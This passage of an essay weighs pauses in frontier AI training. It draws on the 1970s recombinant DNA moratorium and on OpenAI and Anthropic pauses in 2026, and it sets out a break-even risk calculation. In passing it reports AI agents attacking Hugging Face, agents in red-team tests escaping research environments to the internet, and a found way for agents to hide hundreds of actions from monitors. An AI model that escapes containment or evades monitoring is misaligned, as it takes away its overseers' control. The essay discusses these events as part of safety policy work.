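The comparison with those years seems too pessimistic, because researchers now have very capable models to study and are far from understanding them. In early 2025, researchers discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before. They could still have run the experiment if every developer had stopped scaling on the day of that release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a pause, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into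 how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

But some hazards appear only in more capable systems. GPT-4 could not have organised 700 agents to attack a company, so researchers could have studied it for years without learning much about how such agents cooperate. A pause can therefore reduce the part of u that comes from flaws the next model will share with existing ones. It does little about dangers that depend on new abilities, except by giving developers time to strengthen general safeguards. Researchers would presumably also learn more in the first months of a pause than in its tenth year, so Belrose's objection is stronger against a long pause.

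The same is true of her worry about computer chips. A pause on training would probably not stop chipmakers from improving their products, and between 2006 and 2021 the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the computing power per dollar would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to notice and correct problems. After a one-year pause, the increase would be only about 1.3-fold. Supporters also answered that they wanted a pause as a stopgap until international rules were ready, and that those rules would prevent a sudden rush.

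### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists stopped some of their own research in the 1970s because they could not estimate its dangers. They had learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

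In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that depended on the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

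The scientists at Asilomar had learned little about how dangerous the experiments were, and they said the risks were very hard to estimate. They ended the moratorium because they had agreed on how to contain a mistake. Researchers would use stronger physical barriers for riskier work, together with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Creating a suitable strain was harder than some participants had expected, and Roy Curtiss's laboratory did not have one ready until 1976.

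Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments that the guidelines allowed. In the late 1970s, for example, American researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. The government began to relax the guidelines in 1978.

Asilomar supports Belrose's point that people learn by experimenting, but it also shows that a short pause can make the experiments safer. The moratorium limited exposure while scientists worked out containment, and it delayed the most worrying research by less than a year. AI developers would find this harder to copy. The biologists were a fairly small community, worked mostly with public money, and could keep their bacteria in a sealed room without having to guard against deliberate attempts to escape.

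### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's first pause, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the second. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's delay.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
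|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Safer research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Fixes for the flaws found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
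| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next model | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Enough progress on safety and security |

OpenAI used the August pause to isolate untrusted code more strictly and remove shared services that agents might exploit. It also set a rule that if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, they should pause the activity. The company estimated that the extra monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

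In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's pause therefore made other companies safer too.

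OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A route that is harder to exploit could still exist. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it in October.

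These were useful discoveries, but developers already had "an agent escapes" on their lists of hazards. The September pause therefore seems to have lowered the p terms, the bounds on listed hazards, more than it lowered u. Eleven days may be too short to expect anything else. The work also depended on running capable agents, so a halt to training doesn't have to deprive researchers of the systems they need to study, although a badly planned one could. In August, OpenAI had to prioritize moving its safety research into the new secure environments, which suggests that the pause had interrupted some of it.

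Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its November delay is the only one in the table that did not follow an incident or a warning. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was building restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its models. Scripps News adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models.

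An outsider can't easily tell whether a company gives anything up by such a delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage, though one day's price is weak evidence. At the end of November, OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for two months, and Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it was not satisfied by January.

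### If rivals keep going

Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A leader that stopped for six weeks would probably keep most of its lead. If it stopped alone for a year, it would probably fall behind its American rivals and lose most or all of its lead over Chinese developers.

If one company stopped alone, people would instead face the unidentified hazards of a rival's model. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated why a company might refuse to stop. Suppose the company believes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds the technology itself, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then look worse than continuing, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

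This reasoning is valid, but every company can use it because, as Siméon Campos complained, each believes it is one of the careful ones. If they are all wrong, they race for no benefit. The argument also depends on the company losing its lead, so it hardly applies to a pause of a few weeks. It does help explain why a company might ask for limits on everyone while refusing to stop alone. According to A News, OpenAI similarly cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

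If all developers paused together, none would fall behind the others, but somebody would have to check that they had stopped. Belrose shared Holden Karnofsky's fear that companies would exploit loopholes. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join laboratories in countries outside the agreement, perhaps working remotely. She thought that a world authority strong enough to prevent this might become a permanent tyranny. Limited inspections of large data centres would presumably carry less of that risk, but they would get harder as chips became cheaper and more efficient.

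In autumn 2026, governments showed little interest in a joint pause. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to a surprise but doesn't restrict what either builds.

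### A break-even calculation

A short calculation shows how these arguments fit together. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that u is 2%, and that a year's pause removes a quarter of it, or 0.5 percentage points. Meanwhile, progress by less careful rivals adds 0.3 points. Total risk falls by 0.2 points. In general, if the pause removes a share r of u and the rivals' progress adds c, then:

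net reduction in risk = r × u − c

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Removed by the pause | Added by rivals | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | Falls by 0.2 |
| Research removes a tenth of u | 0.2 | 0.3 | Rises by 0.1 |
| u is 1% | 0.25 | 0.3 | Rises by 0.05 |
| Rivals add twice as much | 0.5 | 0.6 | Rises by 0.1 |
| Every developer pauses | 0.5 | 0 | Falls by 0.5 |

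Changing one input at a time, the pause stops reducing risk if research removes less than 15% of u, if u is below 1.2%, or if rivals add more than 0.5 points. So someone can believe unidentified hazards are serious and still oppose a pause by one company, because they doubt the company would learn much or because they expect its rivals to add too much risk.

However, u and c probably rise together, since the rivals' models have unidentified hazards too. If c is always 15% of u, the pause reduces risk whenever research removes more than 15% of u, however large u is. Two people who disagree about u could then still agree on whether a pause reduces risk.

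They would still need to know the size of u to decide whether the pause was worth a year's delayed benefits. If the catastrophe is extinction, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points saves an expected 16 million of the eight billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would have to cause more than a quarter as many deaths as a normal year to outweigh this. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the pause saves an expected 2,000, and delaying one good medicine could cause more deaths than that.

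The pauses of 2026 don't supply the missing figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported how many flaws they fixed or what kind they were, but a company can fix 18,000 flaws without knowing what share of the dangerous ones it has found.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on governments to pace the development of frontier AI. That September, Amodei (2026) similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that a more capable system behaving like the agents in the Hugging Face attack could do far more damage.

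In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if developers used that time well. He would not halt training. If developers were two years from a critical level, halving their speed would mean they reached it in four, giving safety researchers two extra years.

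Halving the speed may be less drastic than it sounds. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, ABC News reports. Half that speed would return the company to its 2025 pace.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He accepted that some cooperation between competitors would need government support for legal reasons.

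On 30 November, he outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI improves itself, and stop developers from passing certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved enough.

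The proposed speed limit would do the most about hazards nobody has identified. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) explains that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors. If a model had an unforeseen flaw, people would have a chance to notice it before the model could pass it on. The delay would also recur with each generation. A developer that needed four months to build each new model with the help of the last would need about six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, which gives its researchers much less time to notice anything unexpected.

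Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against model theft, to stop rivals from catching up. In the calculation's terms, he is trying to reduce c so that developers can slow down. But these controls don't restrain careless developers at home, so he needs the domestic law as well.

Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's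 standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He also thinks the company encourages others to race by racing itself.

Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would not have to reduce u for such systems, because nobody would build them. However, officials would have to recognise in advance which models were too powerful.

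### Preparing before deciding

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the employees' letter in August 2026. They found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI's development or how severe the risks would be. They were also unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulated badly.

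Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger turned out to be small. It recommends that companies share more about how far they have automated their research, and that governments hire people who can interpret that information. It also recommends faster work on technology that would let rivals verify each other's promises, and on ways for society to withstand and recover from shocks.

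If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first specify the point at which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues say this would be impossible without preparation.

Better information would help people estimate what a pause could achieve, and verification could turn a pause by one company into a pause by several. These measures are probably worth taking whether or not a pause is a good idea. But most of them do little to reduce exposure to an unidentified hazard while preparations continue, and the proposed threshold would catch such a hazard only if it arose from automated research. Fist and Khan's plan therefore relies on there still being time to prepare.

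### When should a pause end?

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to agree on and to check. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the leading developers ignored it. With a fixed date, everyone knows how long the pause will last, and no company has to trust a rival's judgement about when to resume. But the pause ends even if nobody has learned anything, and developers may spend it preparing to restart as fast as possible.

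Ending the pause at a research milestone, such as a reliable way to monitor models that don't write down their reasoning, ties its length to progress. It may also give companies a strong reason to fund the research. But nobody can say how long the research will take, and a method could meet the milestone and still miss hazards it was never meant to detect. Companies would also want to declare success early, and Joe Collman's panel of outside researchers was meant to prevent them from doing so.

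Requiring an accepted safety case addresses u more directly, because an independent authority would have to agree that the remaining risk was low enough. It also allows work to resume in stages, as recombinant DNA research did after Asilomar. The first stage would be models on isolated networks. But for the most capable models in their widest uses, the pause could last indefinitely.

A pause could also combine a minimum length with a condition, as Anthropic's delay does, although Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the condition. For a company acting alone, competition may matter more than the rule it chooses. If its lead is three months, it will face heavy pressure to resume after three months, even if it has promised to wait for a milestone or a safety case. An open-ended condition is therefore much more credible if the company's main rivals have accepted it too.
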